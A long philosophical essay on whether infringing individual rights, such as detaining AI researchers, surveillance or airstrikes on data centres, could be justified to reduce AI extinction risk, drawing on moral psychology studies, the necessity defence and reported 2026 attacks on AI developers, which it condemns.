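Limited aggregation gives a less obvious answer. Few people would think you had a duty to accept an extra one-in-1,000 risk of death to spare a stranger a year in jail. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of death from driving 500 miles at about one in a million, so this would be like driving half a million miles. The gains in the detention case may therefore count, and eight billion of them add up to far more than the researchers' losses.

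The killing variant is harder to judge, because you have to do more to save a stranger's life than to spare them a year in jail. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. He has to cross, even at a very small risk that a car will kill him. It is less clear that he would have to if the risk were one in 1,000.

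For a shift of 0.0001 points, or one in a million, the answer is easier. You would surely have to drive 500 miles to spare someone a year in jail, so gains of that size don't count against the researchers' claims, however many billions of people receive them. Voorhoeve's test therefore works rather like a shift floor, but its minimum has a rationale and depends on how much the victim loses. Like a shift floor, it has trouble with acts that add up, because a hundred gains of 0.1 points are much more likely to count together than separately.

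Voorhoeve's test is also about whom to help, whereas the detention harms some people to benefit others. Lazar warns that the question is whether you would have to forgo a benefit, not whether you would have to impose a burden on yourself. Even if the small gains pass the test, they must still be large enough in total to cross the threshold for infringing the researchers' rights.

### The detention judged by outcomes

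Curran argues that efforts against AI catastrophes fare badly even if we judge by outcomes. In one example, Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

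Everyone shares the same risk. Either the catastrophe happens and 100 million people die, or nobody dies. The research would not save 50 people in any possible outcome, and there is a 99.99995% chance that it would save no one. If each person instead faced a separate risk of death, around 100 people would die without the research and around 50 with it. Arthur could then tell the ten patients that he had let them die to save about 50 others.

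The same difference matters in the detention case. The table compares the shared risk with an imaginary version in which AI threatens each person separately, like a disease that doesn't spread.

| | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death without the detention | 10% | 10% |
| Each person's risk of death with the detention | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Expected lives saved | 8 million | 8 million |
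| Lives actually saved | About 8 million | Probably none, but a 0.1% chance of 8 billion |

Each person's prospects are the same in both versions, so the two are equivalent when judged beforehand, but they are very different when judged by outcomes. If the risks are separate, the government can be practically certain that the detention will save about eight million people, each of whom has far more at stake than a year in jail. If the risk is shared, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that the detention will save everyone.

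Curran reduces each person's complaint about dying in proportion to how unlikely the act is to make the difference. In the detention case, each complaint then shrinks to a thousandth of a death, or 18 days in jail. So judging by outcomes leaves the same weak claims as judging beforehand when the risk is shared, though the two methods can give opposite answers when the risks are separate.

Curran would not let us add up even these claims. Arthur can't justify himself to the patients by saying that he expects to save anybody, and Curran thinks it would be disrespectful to let them die for the sake of such heavily reduced complaints. The government can't tell the researchers that it expects to save anybody either. But the detention is a harder case, because a researcher's claim is only about 20 times as strong as each claim on the other side, while each of Arthur's patients has a claim two million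 times as strong. If we may add up complaints only when we expect to save someone, the rule is as strict as a shift floor of 50 points and would forbid the detention even if it removed the whole 10% risk.

In Curran's view, the complaints are weak because the act reduces the risk so little. This is true whether the risk was high or low to begin with, so it doesn't help to point out that some catastrophes are much more likely than the one in Arthur's case.

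#### Which step comes first?

A supporter of the detention could reverse the order of Curran's steps. Curran discounts each complaint for improbability and then asks whether it is strong enough to count. The supporter would first ask whether a complaint about dying counts against a complaint about a year in jail, which it obviously does. They would then add up eight billion complaints about dying and multiply by the probability, one in 1,000. The result is equivalent to eight million deaths, which is enough to cross most thresholds.

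Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would save many travellers time but would create a tiny chance of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of an island. If we first ask which complaints count, the travellers' inconvenience doesn't count against a death, so the new route is wrong however small the risk is, a conclusion that hardly anyone could accept.

This is a good reason not to use the reversed order as a general rule. Judging by outcomes also has problems in either order. Suppose a pill would cure everyone's mild illness but kill one unknown person in a billion. Each person might reasonably want to take it, yet somebody will probably die to cure others of a mild illness. If we forbid the pill for that reason, we reject the option that gives each person better prospects, which conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the ex ante Pareto principle.

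In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that contractualism, too, is largely incompatible with longtermism. But Curran acknowledges that the argument could count against limits on aggregation rather than longtermism, because the same limits would probably rule out many ordinary precautions against natural disasters whenever the money could save identifiable people instead. Curran finds it plausible both that no number of small inconveniences can outweigh a life and that working to prevent unlikely catastrophes is at least permissible, but suspects that no moral theory can consistently accommodate both.

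## How do people judge a certain harm against an unlikely rescue?

Curran relies on intuitions about particular cases. Psychologists have put similar cases to thousands of people. These cases involve terrorists, missiles and hostages rather than AI, but in some of them, removing a small risk to many people requires the certain death of one person.

### Ratio, difference and the chance of harm

Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, asked each participant to judge one case. In their first study, Harry can save people from a terrorist attack only if bystanders die. The 110 participants rated how confident they were that he should go ahead, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). If we count any rating above zero as support, 27% supported killing 99 people to save 100, 48% supported killing one to save two, and 80% supported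 killing one to save 100.

Killing 99 to save 100 and killing one to save two both leave one more person alive, but participants gave significantly higher ratings to killing one to save two. They seemed to care about the ratio of lives saved to lives taken, not the difference. In two further studies, the ratio stayed at two to one while the number killed rose from one to 100. Support hardly changed in either study, one with 135 participants who read about Harry and the other with 129 who read about a missile. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that these samples were too small to detect a modest effect of the difference.

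In the missile story, someone has accidentally fired a missile at a house full of people. Bob can destroy it with a rocket, but the explosion will kill people standing in a field. Here 80% supported killing one person to save two, compared with about half in Harry's case. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to act when a story is more concrete. The stories also differ in how the deaths come about. Harry's plan works only if the bystander dies, whereas the deaths in the field are a side effect, and many deontologists find harm easier to justify when it is a side effect. Either way, a threshold measured with one story may not hold for another.

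A study of 616 people varied the chance that Bob's rocket would kill anyone in the field, from 1% to 100%, and adjusted the number of people there to keep the expected deaths the same. The probability made no detectable difference to their answers. For instance, 92% would accept a 1% chance of killing 100 people to save five, and 86% would accept killing one person for certain to save five. On average, people treated a risk of killing much as Huemer recommends, by weighting the wrong by its probability.

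### When the danger is unlikely

The most important result for the detention case comes from a study of 603 people. This time the people in the field were certain to die if Bob fired, and researchers varied the chance that the missile would hit the house if he didn't. As that chance fell, the number of people in the house rose, so firing always saved the same expected number of lives. When the threatened deaths were certain, 84% of participants favoured firing, but only 40% did when the deaths had a 1% chance of happening.

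| Chance that the missile hits the house | Kill 4 to save 5 expected lives | Kill 1 to save 2 expected lives | Kill 1 to save 5 expected lives | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 87% | 93% | 84% |
| 50% | 45% | 80% | 78% | 68% |
| 20% | 66% | 62% | 70% | 66% |
| 10% | 51% | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| 1% | 27% | 50% | 44% | 40% |

In the least popular version, Bob kills four people to remove a 1% chance that 500 others will die. This saves an expected five lives, but there is a 99% chance that all 500 would have survived anyway. Only 27% thought he should fire, compared with 72% when the four deaths were certain to save five people. Support was still only 44% when Bob killed one person to remove the same risk, even though this saves four times as many expected lives per victim. About 40 people judged each version, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall decline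 is clear.

If everyone used an expected-value threshold, support would stay the same down each column. Many people evidently use some other rule. But 40% would still kill to remove a 1% risk, so people did not generally refuse to act on small chances. We can't tell whether individuals have probability floors, because support would decline gradually either if everyone gave less weight to unlikely rescues or if each person had a sharp floor and the floors differed. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same person about several probabilities.

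The design also leaves open whether the low probability put people off. As the probability fell from 100% to 1%, the number of people in danger rose a hundredfold, and participants may have felt that saving 500 people is much less than 100 times as important as saving five. In the case of extinction, a large enough catastrophe might still persuade people who dislike low probabilities, but if people barely respond to larger numbers, replacing 500 people with eight billion might change few minds.

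### Where the probability starts and ends

Bob's rocket removes the whole risk, whereas the detention lowers it from 10.0% to 9.9%. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested with 1,019 people whether it matters where a change in probability starts and ends. In half the cases, Harry saves two people for certain by adding 25 percentage points to the risk that four bystanders will die. In the other half, he kills one bystander to take 25 points off the risk that eight people will die. The table gives participants' average confidence that he should act, again on a scale from −5 to 5.

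| Risk before and after, in either direction | Raising the risk to four bystanders | Lowering the risk to eight people |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0% and 25% | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| Between 25% and 50% | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| Between 50% and 75% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Between 75% and 100% | −0.55 | 0.81 |

People objected more to raising a risk the closer it came to 100%. But when they judged killing someone to lower a risk, the starting level made no significant difference. Killing to reduce a risk from 100% to 75% was about as acceptable as killing to eliminate a 25% risk. A later study of 809 people found the same for reductions of 45 percentage points, from 95% to 50% and from 50% to 5%.

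If this also holds for very small changes, people would judge a reduction from 10.0% to 9.9% much like a reduction from 0.1% to zero. Their judgments would depend on the size of the shift, as they would under a shift floor. Support for firing the rocket had already dropped to 40% when it removed one percentage point of risk, so support would presumably be even lower for a shift of 0.1 points with the same number of expected lives at stake.

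But the smallest reduction in the 2021 experiments was 25 percentage points, 250 times the 0.1-point shift in the detention case. For a shift that small, the starting probability could easily matter. A fall from 0.1% to zero eliminates the danger, while a fall from 10.0% to 9.9% may look like no change.

The findings about raising a risk are more relevant to the company whose new model raises the probability of extinction from 9.9% to 10.0%. In a study of 329 people, participants found raising the bystanders' risk to 50% about equally acceptable whether it started at 0% or 25%. People might therefore pay more attention to the final 10% than to the 0.1 percentage points the company added. The smallest increase that Ryazanov and colleagues tested was 5 percentage points, so applying the findings to the company is also an extrapolation.

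### Do participants believe the numbers?

People often don't accept the probabilities in the story, though all these studies assume that they do. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies, with 968 participants, in which people replaced the stated outcomes with their own estimates of what would happen, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments.

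Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, found the same with two stories. In one, you can steer a truck into a bystander to avoid knocking a car with five passengers off a cliff. In the other, you can push someone off a cliff so that a gangster will spare five hostages. In their second experiment, they told 401 participants that killing the one person would save the five. Participants still put the passengers' chance of survival at about 74% and the hostages' at only about 40%. Of those who had to choose between killing and doing nothing, 73% thought killing was morally better in the truck story and 41% thought so in the hostage story.

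Shou and Song tested whether people chose first and then adjusted their estimates to fit. They asked some participants to give their estimates before choosing, and gave others a third option in which nobody died, so that these participants had nothing to justify. The estimates were similar in every group.

This would be a serious problem for an experiment about AI. Two participants might read that jailing the researchers lowers the probability of extinction from 10.0% to 9.9%, while one thinks AI poses no danger and the other thinks a pause would make things worse. Their answers would then reflect their beliefs about AI as well as their views about rights.

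### Are people threshold deontologists?

Ryazanov and colleagues argue that the judgments in their 2023 experiments, taken together, are consistent only with threshold deontology. Strict consequentialists would kill 99 people to save 100, and absolutists would not kill even one. Support rose from 27% for killing 99 to 80% for killing one, so about half of the participants would probably have answered differently if they had read the other case.

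Doubt about the stated outcomes could produce part of this pattern, however. If you think Harry's plan has only a 95% chance of working, killing 99 people to save 100 saves just 95 in expectation, so a consequentialist would refuse. The same consequentialist would still kill one person to save 100. But doubt can't be the whole explanation, because in Shou and Song's second experiment almost all participants, including those who thought killing was morally worse, gave estimates implying that it would save more lives.

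That could be a constraint against killing, or a consequentialist's belief that killings are especially bad outcomes. Writing about these experiments in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues reply that the people whom Harry could save would also be victims of killing, so such a consequentialist should always prefer one killing to two. This reply works well for the terrorist story but less well for the missile, which someone fired by accident. It also doesn't apply to Sen's kind of consequentialist, who gives extra weight to killings they commit themselves. That view can match a threshold deontologist's verdicts, so asking people for verdicts won't show which of the two views they hold.

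#### Risk aversion

According to prospect theory, an influential account of how people make risky choices, most people prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same expected value, but prefer to gamble when they face losses. The reluctance to kill for an unlikely rescue fits the theory's claim about gains. Its claim about losses implies that people would rather take a 1% chance of killing 100 bystanders than kill one for certain, but participants who judged these cases separately rated them about the same.

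Some evidence also suggests that people are not especially risk-averse about saving lives when nobody has to be killed. Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* describes a captain who can rescue 45 of 50 stranded people for certain or take a 90% chance of rescuing all 50. In another version, the captain can rescue five for certain or take a 10% chance of rescuing all 50. Participants could answer that the captain must choose the certain rescue, must take the gamble or may do either. The least popular answer was that the captain must choose the certain rescue, and Yeo found no sign that answers differed between the two versions.

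Perhaps, then, people object to killing someone for a rescue that may turn out to be unnecessary, rather than to uncertain rescues as such. The evidence is limited, because about half of Yeo's participants failed an attention check, leaving 98 who judged the captain's choice.

#### Subjective utilitarianism

The psychologists Cohen and Ahn propose that people choose whatever has the most value to them personally, a theory they call subjective utilitarianism. They deliberately leave open what this value consists of. Ryazanov and colleagues think threshold deontology better explains why people treat uncertain harms differently from uncertain rescues. They suggest that we have a strict duty not to kill but much freedom in how we help others, so we may prefer a certain rescue to an uncertain one.

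Subjective utilitarianism can accommodate this difference by assuming that people put a high value on rescues that are sure to succeed, but it could have accommodated the opposite result just as easily. Threshold deontology has a milder version of the same problem. It doesn't imply that an unlikely rescue should count for less than its expected value, and Ryazanov and colleagues add the point about our freedom in helping others only after they had the result it is meant to explain. They also acknowledge that their data don't establish what causes people's judgments. Nelkin and colleagues concede that nothing in current deontological theories explains why raising a risk seems worse near 100%.

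The question participants answered is also ambiguous. Yeo points out that someone confident that Harry "should" act may think he is required to act or only permitted to. The difference matters to threshold deontologists, who disagree about whether crossing a threshold creates a duty.

### How far these cases are from extinction

The closest case to extinction comes from an experiment by Nichols and Mallon, which Bartels (2008) describes in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*. In it, billions of people will die from a virus unless someone pushes a man to his death. Most participants (68%) said that pushing him breaks a moral rule, but only 24% said it is wrong all things considered. In Thomson's terms, many seem to have thought that pushing the man infringes his right without violating it. However, the billions were certain to die without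 the push, so the case resembles the hidden nuclear device more than the detention.

The missile study has the opposite limitation. It includes a low probability, but Bob never saves more than five expected lives for each person he kills, compared with eight million in the killing variant. No participants in these experiments judged a case that combined a tiny probability with an enormous catastrophe, and Yeo notes that his findings may not carry over to such cases. A more relevant experiment would keep the shift in probability at 0.1 percentage points and raise the number of people in danger from 500 to everyone on Earth.

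### Are these intuitions evidence about what is right?

Ryazanov and colleagues treat judgments about cases as one kind of evidence within reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting our principles and these judgments until they fit together. We may end up rejecting a common judgment if it conflicts with principles we have better reason to believe.

Some of the judgments in these experiments look unreliable. Bartels gave 71 students dilemmas and found that they were less willing to sacrifice someone when the harm was described more vividly, although the numbers of lives were the same. In one of the 2021 studies, participants compared two plans for saving two people. One plan raised the risk of death for four bystanders from 0% to 95%, and the other raised it for a different four from 95% to 100%. Participants had no significant preference, although the first plan adds 3.8 expected deaths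 and the second adds 0.2. It is hard to think of a principle that would justify accepting 19 times as many expected deaths.

People have a plausible reason to be reluctant to kill for an unlikely rescue, since the victim will probably have died for nothing. Their reluctance therefore deserves more weight and is some evidence against an expected-value threshold. But they might change their minds if they considered a hundred small reductions that together remove the whole risk, and none of these experiments included that case.

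## What would justify infringing rights to lower AI extinction risk?

Participants in these experiments could assume that only killing someone would save the others, because this was part of the scenario. A government that wanted to jail the researchers would have to establish for itself that only jailing them would save others. It would also have to answer questions that the experiments leave out, such as who gave it the authority and what it would owe the researchers afterwards.

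### Five further conditions

Criminal law has long dealt with similar questions through the defence of necessity, which lets people break the law to prevent a greater harm, as when a hiker breaks into a cabin to escape a sudden storm. In *Torture, Necessity and Existential Politics*, Kutz examines a 2002 memorandum in which lawyers for the Bush administration tried to extend this defence to torture. He argues that the defence covers an act only if the threat is virtually certain, the act is highly likely to avert it, and it is highly likely that there are no other options.

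The detention fails this test. The probability of extinction is only 10%, and jailing the researchers would lower it only to 9.9%. Kutz also found no case in Anglo-American law that excused assaulting or killing innocent people who were not already in danger. The law has come closest to excusing a killing when everyone would probably have died otherwise, as in an overcrowded lifeboat. The researchers would die in an extinction too, but there is a 90% chance that it won't happen even if nobody jails them.

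A threshold deontologist doesn't have to accept a test this strict, which would rule out infringing rights to prevent any moderate risk. But the ideas behind it suggest conditions that an act should meet even when it would save enough lives:

- No less harmful act would achieve the same end.
- There is good evidence that the act will work.
- The act infringes rights no more than the end requires.
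- Whoever decides has the authority to do so.
- The victims receive redress.

Each of these is harder to meet when an act changes the probability of a disaster only slightly.

For one thing, there are usually many ways to achieve a small reduction. Instead of jailing the 1,000 researchers, a real government could offer each of them $1 million to take a year off, or spend the same $1 billion on safety research. If the research removed 1% of the risk, the probability would fall by the same 0.1 percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 1% reduction too, though for a much smaller risk. There may also be more time to try the alternatives, since a disaster that might come at some point this century seldom forces a decision within hours.

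A small expected reduction can also come with a serious chance of raising the probability of extinction. One detention might have a 95% chance of lowering that probability by slightly more than 0.1 points and a 5% chance of no effect, for an expected fall of 0.1 points. The detention in the earlier gamble has the same expected effect, but a 40% chance of raising the probability by 0.5 points. An expected-value threshold treats the two detentions alike, whereas a requirement of good evidence could permit the first and forbid the second.

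The condition that an act infringe rights no more than is necessary to achieve the end assumes that at some point the government has done enough. Once the police have defused a bomb, for example, they have no reason to keep torturing anyone. But the probability of extinction never reaches zero, so there is always more to gain. If jailing 1,000 researchers lowers it to 9.9%, jailing another 1,000 might lower it to 9.8%. Unless the government sets an acceptable level of risk in advance, the condition requires it to use the mildest measures first but sets no point at which it must stop.

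Authority matters more when people disagree about the facts. Nobody in the bomb story doubts that the bomb would kill people, but the worried and sceptical forecasters disagreed more than a hundredfold about the risk from AI. An official who picks one group's figure has already made much of the decision. A legislature can at least make that choice in public. Kutz points out that if good results were enough to make power legitimate, any effective and benevolent despot could claim legitimacy.

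The government could compensate the researchers for their year in detention, but there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that detaining them would save nobody.

Kutz thinks that conditions like these can't justify thresholds for the most serious rights. He argues that once we accept that saving enough lives can justify an exception, all that's left to dispute is how many lives are enough. He thinks necessity properly overrides only rights that exist because they are useful to society, such as property rights. A state may take someone's land for a public purpose if it compensates the owner, but the right against torture limits what any state may do.

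Threshold deontologists can reply that they are not just arguing about how many lives justify infringing a right, because an act that fails one of the conditions is wrong however many lives it might save. This reply works only if each condition must be met separately. If a large enough catastrophe could make up for poor evidence or missing authority, failing those conditions would only raise the number of lives needed to justify the act.

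### A worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among the best-known people warning that AI could cause extinction. His *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) proposes an international ban on making AI more capable. Countries would gather the chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres, where they could be used only under international supervision.

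Yudkowsky denies that partial measures bring partial benefits. He thinks shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay extinction slightly, because everyone else would carry on. If he is right, detaining 1,000 researchers would achieve almost nothing, while a ban that covered every country might remove most of the risk. A threshold deontologist could then support the ban without deciding whether small reductions in risk can justify infringing rights. But the sceptical forecasters put the risk at 0.12%, so by their estimate even a perfect ban could lower it by only about as much as the detention does.

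The ban meets the other conditions much better than the detention does. Yudkowsky stresses that lawful force should be predictable, and that people should be able to avoid it by following the rules. The jailed researchers have broken no law. If a government first bans their work, and then jails only those who continue it, everyone can avoid jail by obeying the ban.

The ban would also mainly affect property rights, which Kutz thinks necessity can override. If AI companies are imposing an unjustified risk on everyone, the ban might not override any of their rights. But it could delay medical treatments for people who are ill now, and they couldn't avoid that loss by obeying the law.

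Yudkowsky says that people who resent the ban will at least survive, which they otherwise wouldn't. This is a good defence if extinction is nearly certain without a ban. If the probability of extinction is 10%, these people would most likely have survived anyway, and the ban needs a different defence, such as that it is a fair rule that applies to everyone.

### Surveillance

A ban needs some way of detecting people who break it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world argument, from 2019, illustrates how intrusive this could become. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. One day we may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys civilisation, for instance because it lets almost anyone kill millions of people. To survive, the world might have to be able to stop every individual who tried to use it. Bostrom imagines a system in which everybody wears a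 device that records them constantly, though he acknowledges that it could itself lead to tyranny.

Constant surveillance would infringe the privacy of eight billion people, nearly all of whom would never build anything dangerous. Unlike in the detention case, the people whose rights are infringed would also benefit from the lower risk. By the earlier comparison between jail and death, lowering each person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth as much to them as avoiding 18 days in jail, and many people would refuse to be recorded for life in exchange for that. A reduction of 10 percentage points would be worth as much as avoiding about five years in jail, and more people might accept surveillance in exchange for that.

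As long as dangerous AI requires large numbers of specialised chips, inspectors can use the milder method of watching the chips instead of the people. Yudkowsky notes that the world has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without making everyone obey an international agency every day. But if people could one day train such systems on ordinary computers, watching chips would no longer be enough. The case for watching people would become stronger, even though they had done nothing to weaken their right to privacy.

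### Airstrikes on data centres

In a 2023 article in *TIME*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Some critics described this as a call to bomb data centres in general. He has since explained that he meant conventional strikes to enforce an international ban, as a last resort after diplomacy had failed. He would support such a strike even against North Korea, which he does not expect to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He wants governments to make the threat plain in advance so that they never have to carry it out.

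Whether such a strike could be justified depends heavily on how much it lowers the probability of extinction. Suppose that destroying a data centre lowers that probability by 0.1 percentage points, which saves eight million expected lives, but has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The risk of war amounts to 10 million expected deaths, so even a simple consequentialist would call off the strike. If the data centre instead had a 10% chance of producing an AI that kills everyone, destroying it would save 800 million expected lives. Yudkowsky has a case more like the second in mind, but a government would have to work out which case it faced from whatever it knew about a hostile country's secret project.

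*You can't trust violence*, a 2026 post by an AI safety advocate, says it is hard to imagine a more legitimate use of force than a government preventing everyone's death. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay objects that states can also be lawless and unpredictable. His proposal also raises a problem of authority, because the country most likely to need threatening is one that never signed the treaty. Its government can reasonably say that it didn't agree to the rule, though it would be endangering people in other countries without their consent.

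### Attacks on developers

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told the police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the co-founder disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders and was still missing in April 2026. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI accused him of betraying its commitment to nonviolence. He had been due to stand trial for blocking OpenAI's doors, and Techdirt quotes him as saying that the defendants had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop the company from developing superintelligence.

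On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had allegedly then gone to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

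A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre project. The attacker left a note that read "no data centers", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Nothing in the note suggests the motive was fear of extinction.

Organisations that warn about AI condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute called it "utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). PauseAI said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public server, none an explicit call to violence, but had never had a role in the organisation (*Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence*, 2026). Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting after being told it would.

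#### Ineffective or wrong?

Yudkowsky argues against such attacks mainly on the grounds that they wouldn't work. Companies would replace any executive or researcher, and the public would turn against the attackers' cause. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that attacks would probably unite the labs' employees and lead them to treat safety advocates as enemies.

One critic, summarised in The AI Daily Brief, objected that condemnations like these rest mainly on costs and benefits rather than on simply not wanting violence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, allows no exceptions and says that private violence would be immoral even if it worked. He thinks people dwell on its ineffectiveness because almost everyone already agrees that it is immoral. Yudkowsky is less absolute about breaking the law. In a reply to critics, quoted in *Eliezer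 had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he says that one can make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery.

If an attack makes extinction no less likely, it saves nobody in expectation, so it can't reach any threshold. That alone condemns the attack on Altman's home. But if this were the only objection, the victim's safety would depend on the attacker's forecast, and under an expected-value threshold an attacker might need to be only slightly more than 50% confident of lowering the risk. The other conditions give firmer protection. Nobody has authorised private individuals to weigh other people's lives against their own estimates of extinction risk. They also have alternatives in campaigning and voting, and no way to compensate anyone they kill.

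Some critics argue that anyone who believes in a serious risk of extinction should accept violence. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* suggests that for a consistent utilitarian, even a modest probability of extinction starts to justify alarming acts. This is a fair worry about an expected-value threshold, which could permit killing someone to reduce extinction risk by one in 8 million. But it doesn't apply to people who accept stricter constraints, or to utilitarians who expect violence to backfire. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that high stakes don't make a bad strategy good.

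Goldman also quotes the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who thinks warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. PauseAI replies that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone. If Weiss-Blatt is right, it could be dangerous to tell people that rights give way when enough lives are at stake, even if that is true.

### A rule that is absolute in practice

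Someone who believes in thresholds could still treat the ban on harming innocent people as absolute in practice, on the grounds that people who think they have reached a threshold are usually mistaken. Suppose that officials consider jailing innocent people in 1,000 situations, and that this would be right in only one of them. They have a 99% chance of recognising that one, but they also wrongly judge that jailing is justified in 5% of the others. They will jail innocent people about 51 times, and only about one of those decisions will be right. So an official who concludes that the threshold has been reached has a 98% chance of being wrong.

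However, the number of mistakes alone does not justify the rule. If the genuine detention saves eight million expected lives and each mistaken one is as bad as 20 deaths, 50 mistakes are as bad as 1,000 deaths, and letting officials use their judgement still has the higher expected value. The argument for the rule works only if mistakes can also make extinction more likely. Even a small increase could be enough. If the genuine detention lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and each mistaken one raises it by 0.002 points, the 50 mistakes cancel the whole benefit.

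The danger grows when many people act independently on the same reasoning. Suppose that 1,000 people each consider an attack that would make extinction more likely, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. About ten of them will attack, and at least one almost certainly will. Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse. If thousands of equally worried people have held back, their restraint is evidence that a person who feels justified in acting has made a mistake.

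Governments can make similar mistakes. The lawyers whose memorandum Kutz criticises defended torture as a response to a particular threat, but they also argued that no law passed by Congress could limit how the president fought a war. Kutz concludes that if any institution adopts a principle permitting torture, innocent people will routinely be abused. A power to jail people to reduce extinction risk would be even harder to control, because nobody could show that a particular detention had been pointless.

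#### What about a real emergency?

An absolute rule would fail in a real emergency. If extinction were certain unless the government jailed 1,000 people for a year, keeping the rule would kill everyone, including those 1,000. To handle such cases, Kutz separates necessity as a fact from necessity as a justification, so that we can admit our principles have limits without writing exceptions into the law or calling them justified. An official who broke the rule would then presumably have to answer for it afterwards. This might work when the threat is a bomb, but in the detention case, a court could not find out whether the official had saved anyone.

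But the detention isn't that kind of emergency, because nobody can observe a 0.1-point shift and any claim of one depends on a disputed forecast. A rule could therefore make an exception for a disaster that is plain to everyone and still forbid the detention.

Such a rule has the same drawback as a shift floor, since it could forbid a hundred small measures that together would remove the whole risk. Still, a legislature could examine all hundred as a single policy with a large expected effect. An individual official considering one of them could not, and neither could a private citizen.

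### Present harms and extinction

Much of the public dispute about AI extinction is about where attention should go, rather than whether violence is justified. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, especially to disadvantaged groups. They also warn that longtermism can permit sacrificing present people's rights to prevent a prophesied extinction.

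In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that making extinction a priority would draw governments' and researchers' limited attention away from problems such as biased decisions and mass surveillance. Reducing extinction risk can also conflict with solving other problems. For example, limiting the open release of AI models might keep dangerous systems out of circulation, but could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues still do not want to ignore extinction altogether.

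Funding research on extinction instead of research on biased algorithms may be a bad choice, but it doesn't usually infringe anyone's rights, so thresholds have little to do with it. Jecker and colleagues' warning about sacrificing people's rights does apply to a threshold theory on which a tiny chance of saving vast numbers of future people can override a right. They deny that extinction wrongs the people who never exist because of it. A threshold theory that didn't count those people, and that required a large change in the probability of extinction, would answer much of their worry while still allowing a government to spend money on preventing extinction.

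Richards and colleagues ask why people who find extinction by AI plausible don't want to bomb data centres. They suspect most AI researchers would reject bombing because, at some level, those researchers regard extinction as a distant likelihood. But a researcher could believe the risk is 10% and still think bombing would violate people's rights or do no good. Their argument works only if any plausible risk of extinction crosses the threshold for infringing rights and no other conditions apply.

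Richards and colleagues also compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. This is a reasonable objection to arguments that rely on infinite stakes, but a 10% chance of losing eight billion lives is serious even though the loss is finite. They think the real probability is extremely low, and many of their opponents disagree with them mainly about that.

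The forum post *On extinction risk over time and AI* takes the other side, saying that the benefits of AI are "meaningless if the price is everyone on earth dying". It argues that if we accept a risk of extinction whenever the benefits seem large enough, we will eventually go extinct, so we have to start refusing such risks now. It makes exceptions if AI would lower the overall risk or prevent a fate worse than extinction.

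Taking a 0.1% risk 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of extinction, but taking it ten times gives only a 1% chance. The argument therefore supports a limit on the total risk rather than a ban on every risk. Similar reasoning counts against the detention. If a government jails innocent people whenever this lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it may end up jailing a great many, so there should be a limit on that too.

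The post says that benefits are worth little if everyone dies. The same point about a right to liberty is persuasive when we have to choose between respecting the right and surviving. In the detention case, however, detaining the researchers prevents extinction in only one of the 1,000 futures. In the 900 where humanity survives either way, their rights matter as much as they ever did. In the 99 where humanity dies out despite the detention, the researchers have spent one of their last years in jail, which may make the loss worse.
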